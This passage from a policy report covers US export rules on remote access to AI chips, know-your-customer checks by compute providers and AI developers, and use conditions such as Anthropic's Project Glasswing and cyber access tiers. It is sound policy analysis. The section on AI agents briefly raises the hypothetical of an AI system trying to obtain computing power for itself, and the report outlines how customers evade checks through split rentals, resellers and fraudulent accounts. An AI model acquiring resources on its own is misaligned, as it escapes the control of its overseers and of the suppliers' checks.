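| NVIDIA B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the trigger "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a license, more than twice the new figure. The comparison is rough because the older figure limited shipments, while the new one measures the computing power that covered companies can access.

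A company with 757 H100s, just below the trigger, could complete about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year if it ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is slightly less than the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> used in the abandoned US control on weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A company with 757 H100s would have that many chip-hours in about five months. The trigger is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training in a single data center, but a company could still train a very useful model without reaching it.

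TPP measures speed, so the trigger appears to depend on how many chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them. If so, renting 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, but renting 700 for five years would not.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the trigger by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings.

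#### Which customers count

A customer's own location doesn't determine whether the rule covers it. For example, the rule covers a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing, even if all the company's staff work in Singapore.

The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country is working for a company from a restricted one. According to the preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, this includes a customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Including customers that provide models could make the rule very broad. If a French developer rents 2,000 chips in Norway and a Chinese bank is one of its thousand customers, it is hard to say how many of those chips are "for" the bank.

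BIS expects background checks to go beyond the headquarters test. They must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located in a restricted country, not just by a parent company there. BIS says this is meant to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spinoffs. If an investor in Shanghai personally owns a startup in Dubai, the check should reveal the investor, but it is less clear that the startup counts toward the trigger, since it has no parent company in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the test as covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control. The official wording is narrower, so a cautious operator would probably ask BIS.

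#### The exception for recommender systems

A data center can exceed the trigger without a license if it provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which select the products, videos or posts that a user sees. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

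This exception would help a Chinese shopping or video company keep its foreign service running. But the chips can just as easily train a language model, and the operator may not notice the training if the customer has reserved a whole cluster.

The exception may also be unavailable, because the rule's preamble contradicts it. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by Katten, another law firm, notes that the preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

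### What sellers and operators have to do

Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid having knowledge by choosing not to ask. Before shipping, it must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including who owns and controls them, and be able to show that information to BIS. If the data center won't or can't provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

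A seller that ships without a license must also warn the buyer that switching to a restricted use later would require BIS's permission. The rule still applies after delivery because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. Whoever has the chips when the use changes needs the license, including an operator that played no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that data centers run by American companies are not exempt.

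Operators that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule.

#### A data center with several tenants

Suppose a Norwegian company has 4,000 H100s in a building near Oslo. It rents 1,000 to a Norwegian bank, 1,200 to a German carmaker, 700 to a French AI developer and 600 to a game studio in Singapore whose parent is in Shanghai. The other 500 are idle. The building has about 63 million TPP in total, more than five times the trigger, but only the computing power for covered companies counts toward it.

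The last column of the table applies BIS's current interpretation of the 2023 rule, under which chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

| Variation | TPP for covered companies | License under the new rule? | License under the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The studio rents 600 chips | 9,499,200 | No | No; it has 15% of the site |
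| The studio expands to 760 chips | 12,032,320 | Yes | No; it has 19% |
| The studio keeps its 600 and rents 200 of 2,000 at a linked site in Sweden | 12,665,600 | Yes | No; it has 13% of both sites together |
| The studio keeps its 600 and another Chinese-owned tenant rents 200 | 12,665,600 | Yes, if BIS adds the tenants together | No; they have 20% |
| The studio rents 600 chips in a building that has only 1,000 | 9,499,200 | No | Yes; it has 60% |

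BIS might not add the two Chinese-owned tenants together. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the total as everything that covered companies receive. But Katten describes the trigger as applying to a single company and suggests that operators track the amount for each customer group. It is safer to assume that BIS would add all covered tenants together.

When the studio expands from 600 to 760 chips, the Norwegian operator needs a US license to let an existing customer use 160 idle chips in Norway. After the expansion, new servers for the Norwegian bank would apparently need a license too, because the requirement depends on what the data center does, not on who will use a particular shipment. The operator would therefore have a strong reason to keep its Chinese tenants well below the licensing threshold or turn them away.

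The French developer could cause the same problem without the operator's knowledge. If the developer used 300 of its chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the total for covered companies would rise to 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP. Katten recommends contracts that forbid such work and let the operator audit customers and suspend their service.

### Licenses for five more countries

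The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. BIS said these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS will judge applications partly by how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with it on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

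Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, provided the supplier reports the transactions each month. The reports must identify the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Brazilian hospital therefore needs a license to install covered chips on its own premises, while an American cloud company can install them in a Brazilian data center without one. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries, even over local competitors that have never had a Chinese customer.

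### Why the rule regulates chips instead of the service

BIS regulated the chips according to their use. Declaring that renting out computing power is an export would have directly contradicted its advisory opinions. Export law has long allowed the government to require a license for an ordinary product when the seller knows it is going to a weapons program, and section 744.24 applies the same method to data centers.

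The method works best for new shipments, because a chip sent from California to Oslo is plainly an export and the rental is only the reason it needs a license. Chips made abroad come under a separate BIS rule, which remains in force. The government therefore has a much stronger position than it did with its June order against Anthropic, when it had to argue that customers using a hosted model received something that counted as an export.

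BIS's position on changes of use after delivery is harder to defend, but these changes still fit the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer. Its position is weakest on services that began before the rule, because nothing has been exported or transferred if the same customer keeps using the same chips in the same way. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. That may explain why the stated penalty is the loss of future chips, which BIS can clearly withhold.

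WilmerHale also doubts that existing law authorizes every part of the rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority. That bill has not become law. WilmerHale's doubt is reasonable if the government punishes an operator merely for providing a service, but much less so if the government refuses a license for a new shipment of chips.

The rule applies only to exported chips. National Law Review notes that it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center.

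### Whether these rentals were already unlawful

The most contentious part of the rule is its preamble, in which BIS says that the 2023 restriction "is not, and has never been" limited to chips whose recipient or end user is a Chinese company. According to BIS, it also applied when such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises anyone who violated the restriction to report the violation voluntarily.

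Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable. Critics can point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud services. The law firm Wiley concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries.

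BIS can reasonably answer the argument from the opinions, because the opinions concerned the cloud company's service, while the 2023 rule concerned the sale of chips. A seller that equipped a data center solely for one Chinese company could fairly be said to have supplied chips "for" that company, even though the operator was free to provide the service. The May 2025 statement also weakens BIS's position less than it seems to, because it covered every provider that trained models for Chinese companies, including providers whose Chinese customers used only a small share of the chips.

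The 50% test is much harder to defend as an account of what the law already was. BIS derives it from the single word "for", and a seller in 2024 could hardly have guessed that a tenant with 49% of the chips was allowed but one with 51% was not. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not defer to an agency's new interpretation of its own rule if it would unfairly surprise the people who must comply. The government would probably have a good case against a company that used a front to equip a Chinese customer's private cluster, but a poor one against a company that relied on the published opinions.

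This uncertainty can hurt a company even if it is never fined. Reporting an old sale means admitting a violation that may never have occurred, but staying silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS is right that the sale broke the rules. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

### Enforcement and displacement

It is too early to judge the rule by its results. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the deadline for existing services comes four weeks later.

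A practical objection is that BIS can't inspect every data center in the world. Operators already record how many chips each customer uses, but finding out who ultimately owns a customer is much harder. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller in Dubai that rents through another in Cyprus, and the chip seller's records would be accurate but wouldn't name the Chinese company. The seller's knowledge also matters only at the time of the sale. If the operator takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, BIS has to discover it and then act against a foreign company.

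BIS has strong leverage over operators that want to keep buying advanced chips, because the few suppliers of those chips have to follow US law. An operator that hides a tenant risks losing access to the next generation of chips. This threat won't deter a company that plans to buy once and rent out the same chips until they are obsolete.

Foreign governments could fill part of the gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It also reported that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or adding companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers.

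Another objection is that Chinese companies will get their computing power elsewhere. For example, they could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, which would give them 7,000 chips without exceeding the trigger with any one provider. This would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly and fast connections between the sites would probably make them count as "linked". It would suit answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training much more than everyday use.

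Chinese companies could also move their work to the United States. That would defeat the purpose of denying them computing power, but American officials could at least investigate the provider directly and order it to stop. The companies may also obtain some chips at home. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS will consider licenses for H200s in China if, among other conditions, the buyer screens out unauthorized remote users.

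The remaining alternative is Chinese hardware, above all Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world risks violating US export rules, though it can do little about their use inside China. Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent in Malaysia if they could get enough good domestic chips, so the rule probably reduces what they can do for now. But over several years, it also gives Huawei more customers and more money to improve its chips.

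## Checking who the customer is

A chip seller can comply with the November 2026 rule only if the data center operator knows who its tenants are and who owns them. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the supplier may serve it.

Under a license requirement, an official decides whether each transfer can go ahead, while a know-your-customer (KYC) rule leaves that decision to the supplier, which applies criteria set by the government. Under KYC, officials usually see only the cases the supplier reports. This approach is much faster than licensing, and probably the only workable one for a company with millions of customers, but it relies on the supplier to turn away its own business.

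KYC also differs from monitoring what customers do. An identity check shows who a customer is, but not what they will ask a model to do. A microbiologist with genuine papers and bad intentions would pass the check, and only monitoring could catch her. But if the company had never checked her identity, she could open a new account the same day it closed her old one.

### The steps borrowed from banking

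Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their proposal on the duties of American banks. A cloud company that applied the same steps to a Dublin firm wanting to rent chips would:

1. ask for the firm's name, registration, address and directors
2. compare the answers with the Irish company register and the directors' identity documents
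3. find the people who control the firm or own at least 25% of it
4. look for all these names on lists of sanctioned people and restricted companies
5. rate the risk, which might be low for an established manufacturer and high for a month-old firm with unexplained money
6. check again if the owners change or the orders outgrow the stated project
7. report suspicious cases to the government
8. refuse a customer that it can't identify or may not serve
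9. keep records of what it checked and decided

Finding the real owner is often the hardest step. Suppose an investor in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the Dublin firm. His indirect share is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, just below the usual threshold. He may still control the firm if the other shareholders have small stakes, but the cloud company would have to investigate how the firm makes decisions to find out.

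### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute providers

Egan and Heim proposed that the Commerce Department require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, but only for customers using enough of it to train a frontier model. They suggested starting the threshold at roughly the amount used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. Officials would review the threshold regularly and might lower it as developers learned to train with less computation, or raise it as society became better at managing the risks.

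Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total computation without reading its code or data. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, and the provider assumes that H100 chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. One chip-hour then amounts to

989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

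and the threshold is about 14 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim recommended warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer using 10,000 H100s would reach those points after about 29 and 47 days, and the threshold itself after 58. If the customer still hadn't completed the checks, the provider would end its access. In practice, most customers this large negotiate with a sales team beforehand, so the provider could check them before they start.

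A chip-hour count covers everything a customer runs, not just one model. Egan and Heim noted that repeated refinements can bring the total to two to four times the computation in the actual training run, so a customer could reach the threshold while building a model whose training run used only a quarter of that computation. Running a finished model for users also takes chip-hours, and providers can't always distinguish this from training. These errors matter fairly little, because a customer counted by mistake has to prove its identity but doesn't lose access.

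Providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible warning signs include a place on a sanctions list or export blacklist, directors with strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing power than current frontier models need. An honest company trying to build the next frontier model might make the same request, so it can only be a reason to ask questions.

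Egan and Heim wanted to require a license for blacklisted companies above the threshold but opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would send those customers to other suppliers, while a provider can see how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time. The United States has since chosen a much stricter approach. A company with 758 H100s, enough to trigger the November 2026 rule, would need about two years to reach the threshold in the example above.

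### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed checks on a much larger group of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have carried out two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. President Biden's order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

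The proposal covered processing, storage and networks that customers rent, or use in a free trial, to run their own software. It probably would not have covered an ordinary chatbot account, because the user can't install software on the developer's machines.

Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign owners, again with a 25% ownership test. A hacker in Minsk who claimed to live in Ohio would therefore have avoided verification unless his other details showed he was foreign. The bureau asked the public whether the data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

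Each provider could have chosen its own methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also have needed a procedure for customers it couldn't verify, including when to refuse or close an account, and a way for legitimate customers to contest a mistake. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

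American resellers would have had the same duties as the large cloud companies. A cloud company would have had to require its foreign resellers to run an equivalent program, and to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had failed to do so.

A provider would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the training dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the weights. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions for a reportable model separately.

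Beyond KYC, the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary order providers, for up to a year at a time, to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or for people in a country with many malicious users.

The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. For the upper figure, it assumed that all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country also resold cloud services, which it considered unlikely. Nearly all of those resellers had 500 employees or fewer.

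Commenters disagreed more about the method than the aim. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but predicted that the measures would not work. i2Coalition (2024), a group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, warned of harm to its members, to users' privacy and ultimately to national security. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, called the identity checks an important step but advised the bureau to delay the AI reports until allies adopted similar rules, which makes sense if a customer can choose a provider in another country.

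The department never completed the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect AI training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the instruction to propose identity checks remained. No cloud company ever had to carry out these checks under Biden's order, so the order provides no evidence about whether they work, although Ansari describes it as having imposed them and treats it as a working precedent.

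### Checks by model developers

Developers have also introduced their own checks. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring verification from organizations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organization submits a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The check links each account to a real person and makes it harder to replace a closed account, but it doesn't establish who owns the organization.

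Anthropic addresses that gap with an ownership rule. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. A joint venture with a 49% Chinese shareholder falls below that threshold, although Anthropic says it aims to exclude companies under Chinese control.

OpenAI and Anthropic check users more closely when their work involves dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which security professionals who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on defensive work. OpenAI still forbids them to write malware or attack systems without permission. In biology, OpenAI has offered vetted institutions a less restricted version of a model for work such as defense against pathogens. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations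 for similar reasons.

The companies' published safety frameworks commit them to less than these programs might suggest. Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 nor the versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that year committed the company to verifying all its customers. The *Preparedness Framework* lists trust-based access as a safeguard the company may use against misuse. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed trusted users to have a model with reduced safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent protection.

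Customer checks are mostly voluntary in the United States. American sanctions law forbids developers to serve people on the government's sanctions lists, even by mistake, but doesn't require an identity check. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a specific promise to vet users could become enforceable there. The EU's code of practice mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. China has required providers of AI-generated content services to authenticate users' real identities since January 2023, for example through a mobile phone number.

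Chip companies have more legal duties than model developers do. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a know-your-customer (KYC) vetting form in a rule for the factories that make, package and test advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also includes a KYC certificate among the conditions for exporting H200 chips to China.

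| Check in the United States | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Banks identify customers and their owners | Required |
| Chip sellers find out how a foreign data center checks its tenants | Required since November 2026 |
| H200 exporters supply a KYC certificate | Condition of a license |
| Developers screen names against sanctions lists | No set procedure, but serving a listed person is unlawful |
| Cloud companies verify all foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, never required |
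| Developers verify organizations, vet security and biology users, and refuse customers because of their owners | Voluntary |

A company can change its voluntary checks within days when attackers adapt. But it can also drop them when a competitor offers easier access, and a customer it wrongly refuses usually has no right to an explanation. A company that collects too little information may also be unable to limit its response to a sudden order to the customers the order covers. Anthropic, for example, had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it had no nationality data.

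### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people if malicious customers are rare. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its screen catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

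If the company closed every flagged account, it would turn away about 105 honest customers for each malicious one. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would take employees more than 5,000 hours.

Now suppose the developer screens only the 10,000 accounts whose holders ask for its most advanced hacking tools, and these include 80 of the 100 malicious accounts. The same screen flags 76 malicious accounts and about 99 harmless ones.

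| | Screen everyone | Screen those who want hacking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts caught | 95 | 76 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 9,999 | about 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.94% | about 43% |
| Malicious accounts missed | 5 | 24 |

The developer catches 19 fewer malicious accounts but has about 175 flags to review instead of 10,094. Of the 24 it misses, 20 never asked for the hacking tools, so they can probably do less harm. Its flags are right more often only because malicious users are more common in the group it screens. If it screened 10,000 accounts at random, it would expect one to be malicious, and still only about 1% of its flags would be right.

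A 95% catch rate is also very optimistic for an identity check. It can detect forged documents, false addresses and names on a list, but a criminal who uses his own passport and has never been caught looks like any other customer.

### Evasion

A customer can split its purchases among several suppliers so that none of them sees the total. Banks have the same problem with "structuring", in which people divide a large cash deposit into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim thought developers would find it hard to split a training run this way. But splitting would still work for running a finished model, as under the November 2026 rule.

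Suppliers could also compare customer lists. Competition law may restrict this, though US authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. The method can match a customer only if they use recognizably the same identity with both companies.

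Resellers and front companies make it harder to tell who the customer is. The 2024 proposal tried to solve this for resellers by passing the duty to check customers on to them, but a small reseller abroad has much less to lose from poor checks than a large cloud company does.

Egan and Heim had some hope that a new US register of companies' real owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help identify front companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so a cloud company can no longer expect to learn from the register who really owns a new Delaware firm.

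AI agents are a newer complication because they can fill in forms and open accounts on someone's behalf. In 2023, Egan and Heim considered the extreme case of an AI system that tries to obtain computing power for itself, and recommended that suppliers make sure each customer is a legitimate legal entity. For ordinary agents, it is sensible to treat the person or company that authorized the agent as the customer. The supplier could verify them once and link each of the agent's accounts to them. A limit on accounts per person, like OpenAI's 90-day rule, would then stop one person from using an agent to open thousands. The limit doesn't help much if the agent is buying for somebody else, which effectively makes its owner an unregistered reseller.

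### Privacy and small customers

Identity checks create a store of sensitive documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. A supplier could reduce this danger by having a specialist confirm a customer's identity and then delete the document. But investigators may need records later, which is why the 2024 proposal would have required them to be kept for two years. Some users, such as a journalist asking a model about her own government's censorship, also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

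Egan and Heim's scheme would affect privacy much less than the Commerce proposal because it would exempt almost everyone. It would still collect home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers from the owners and senior staff of a few large customers. A company that can spend $50 million on training can meet this requirement, and its bank probably has the same information already. But a student who wants a free trial may have no suitable document or may live in a country the supplier doesn't support.

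The narrow scheme can't replace the broad one. A hacker needs only a small, cheap server, so a threshold set for frontier training would miss nearly all the attackers Trump's 2021 order was aimed at. For hosted models, the obvious compromise is to ask for identification only when a customer wants a sensitive capability. The student wouldn't have to provide it, but the requirement could still burden a freelance security researcher with no employer to vouch for her. Unless such researchers could qualify through their past work, the best defensive tools would go mostly to large companies.

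### Evidence of effect

The most direct evidence on model access comes from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, despite the company's ban on customers in China. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would be unremarkable for an honest business. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company supports tighter controls on China. They show that the ban could be evaded on a large scale, but not how many others it deterred or how much the evasion cost the laboratories.

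Banking has a much longer record. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting increased sharply, but customers also became more evasive. This is good evidence that suppliers take KYC seriously when they expect penalties, but it doesn't show that criminals laundered less money.

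The quality of the checks has also varied widely. For an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for the identification that international standards called for. Firms in traditional tax havens complied with the standards more often than those in wealthy countries such as the United States.

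Reports from banks have the same base-rate problem as the invented example. Europol found in 2017 that authorities in the European Union investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. Compliance is also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Some banks have avoided the cost of individual checks by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money transfer firms.

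Counting correct flags misses part of KYC's benefit, because records also help investigators trace crimes afterwards and the prospect of a check deters some criminals from applying. AI suppliers could measure some of these effects, for instance by comparing how many banned users return before and after the suppliers introduce identity checks. The 2024 proposal would have required each cloud company to report annually how often it could not verify a foreign customer, but the rule never took effect, so no such figures exist.

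## Conditions on what a customer may do

Even a customer who passes an identity check can misuse a model. A use condition limits what a recipient may do with the access, weights or computing power it receives. In 2026 developers used such conditions to give security teams early access to models that the developers considered too dangerous for the public. Such conditions also led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which would not accept a supplier's limits on how it used AI.

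### Where use conditions come from

A use condition can come from a statute, an official license or a developer's contract. The source largely determines who can punish a breach.

A statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Authorities can fine an employer that breaks this rule even if the developer's terms allow the use.

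License terms bind the company that needed the license. For example, the conditions for exporting H200 chips to China include a promise by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. An exporter that breaks the terms of its license can lose it and face penalties.

A contract usually binds only the customer and the developer. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital can go to the police, but it ordinarily can't enforce the developer's terms. The developer might also overlook a breach by a customer it doesn't want to lose. But a contract can forbid things the law allows, which is why developers use contracts to limit military work.

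### Detecting a breach

Most use conditions fall into seven types. How a supplier could notice a breach depends on what it has supplied:

| Condition | Hosted access | Weights | Remote compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned purposes | Software and staff check prompts and answers | Victims, leaks or informers | Power and traffic may reveal training, but not its purpose |
| Required safeguards, such as secure logins | The host can block accounts without them | An audit of the recipient's site | The provider sees its own machines; the rest needs an audit |
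| Logging and retention | The host can keep the logs itself | An audit, though the recipient can alter its logs | Billing records show usage; logs of content need an audit |
| No resale or onward transfer | Too many users or locations on one account | A watermark, if a leaked copy turns up | Unexpected logins or traffic |
| No training of rival models on outputs | Bulk, repetitive questions | A rival model with suspiciously similar answers | Training is visible, but not the source of the data |
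| Incident reports | The host compares reports with its own alerts | Victims or informers | Attack traffic leaving the data center |
| Suspension on request | The host closes the account itself | An audit, which can't rule out hidden copies | The provider ends the rental itself |

Even a host that reads every prompt can't always recognize a banned purpose. For example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find weak points. A tester asks a model much the same questions as a criminal would, but has the system owner's permission. The host therefore needs evidence of that permission from outside the conversation.

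Enforcing the ban on training rival models depends heavily on the developer hosting the model. Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect exchanges with Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could count those exchanges because they passed through its own service. A laboratory with a copy of the weights could have generated the same answers on its own machines without Anthropic seeing them.

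### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started its first restricted program for Mythos on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, including by penetration testing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

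Glasswing members at first had to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic dropped that condition in May. The change was sensible, because a company can't protect itself against a flaw that another member has found but isn't allowed to disclose.

In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic was still developing a formal process for deciding who qualified for its less restricted models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*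 (2026).

#### What members found

Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company said it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding to the load on maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

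The later figures are larger and harder to interpret. Members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning added about 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that the members' figure came from only 33 organizations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws found.

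VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reports much worse results. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in November but marked only 217 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ledger appears to cover open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, while many Glasswing members were repairing their own code. That would explain much of the difference, but it suggests that giving large companies free access does little for volunteer-maintained software.

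In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the results, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. His objection about the missing details is stronger than his claim about Mythos. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Although the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, the gap is large.

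All these figures measure the benefits of access. They don't show whether Anthropic's conditions prevented any misuse.

### The tiers that replaced Glasswing

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger program with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Each tier includes the Mythos models but relaxes their cyber safeguards by a different amount. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks an organization's systems with permission.

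| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Testing firms and organizations' own red teams | Teams with authority to test systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Authorized penetration tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
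| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Professional credentials or past work | Authority for the tests, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

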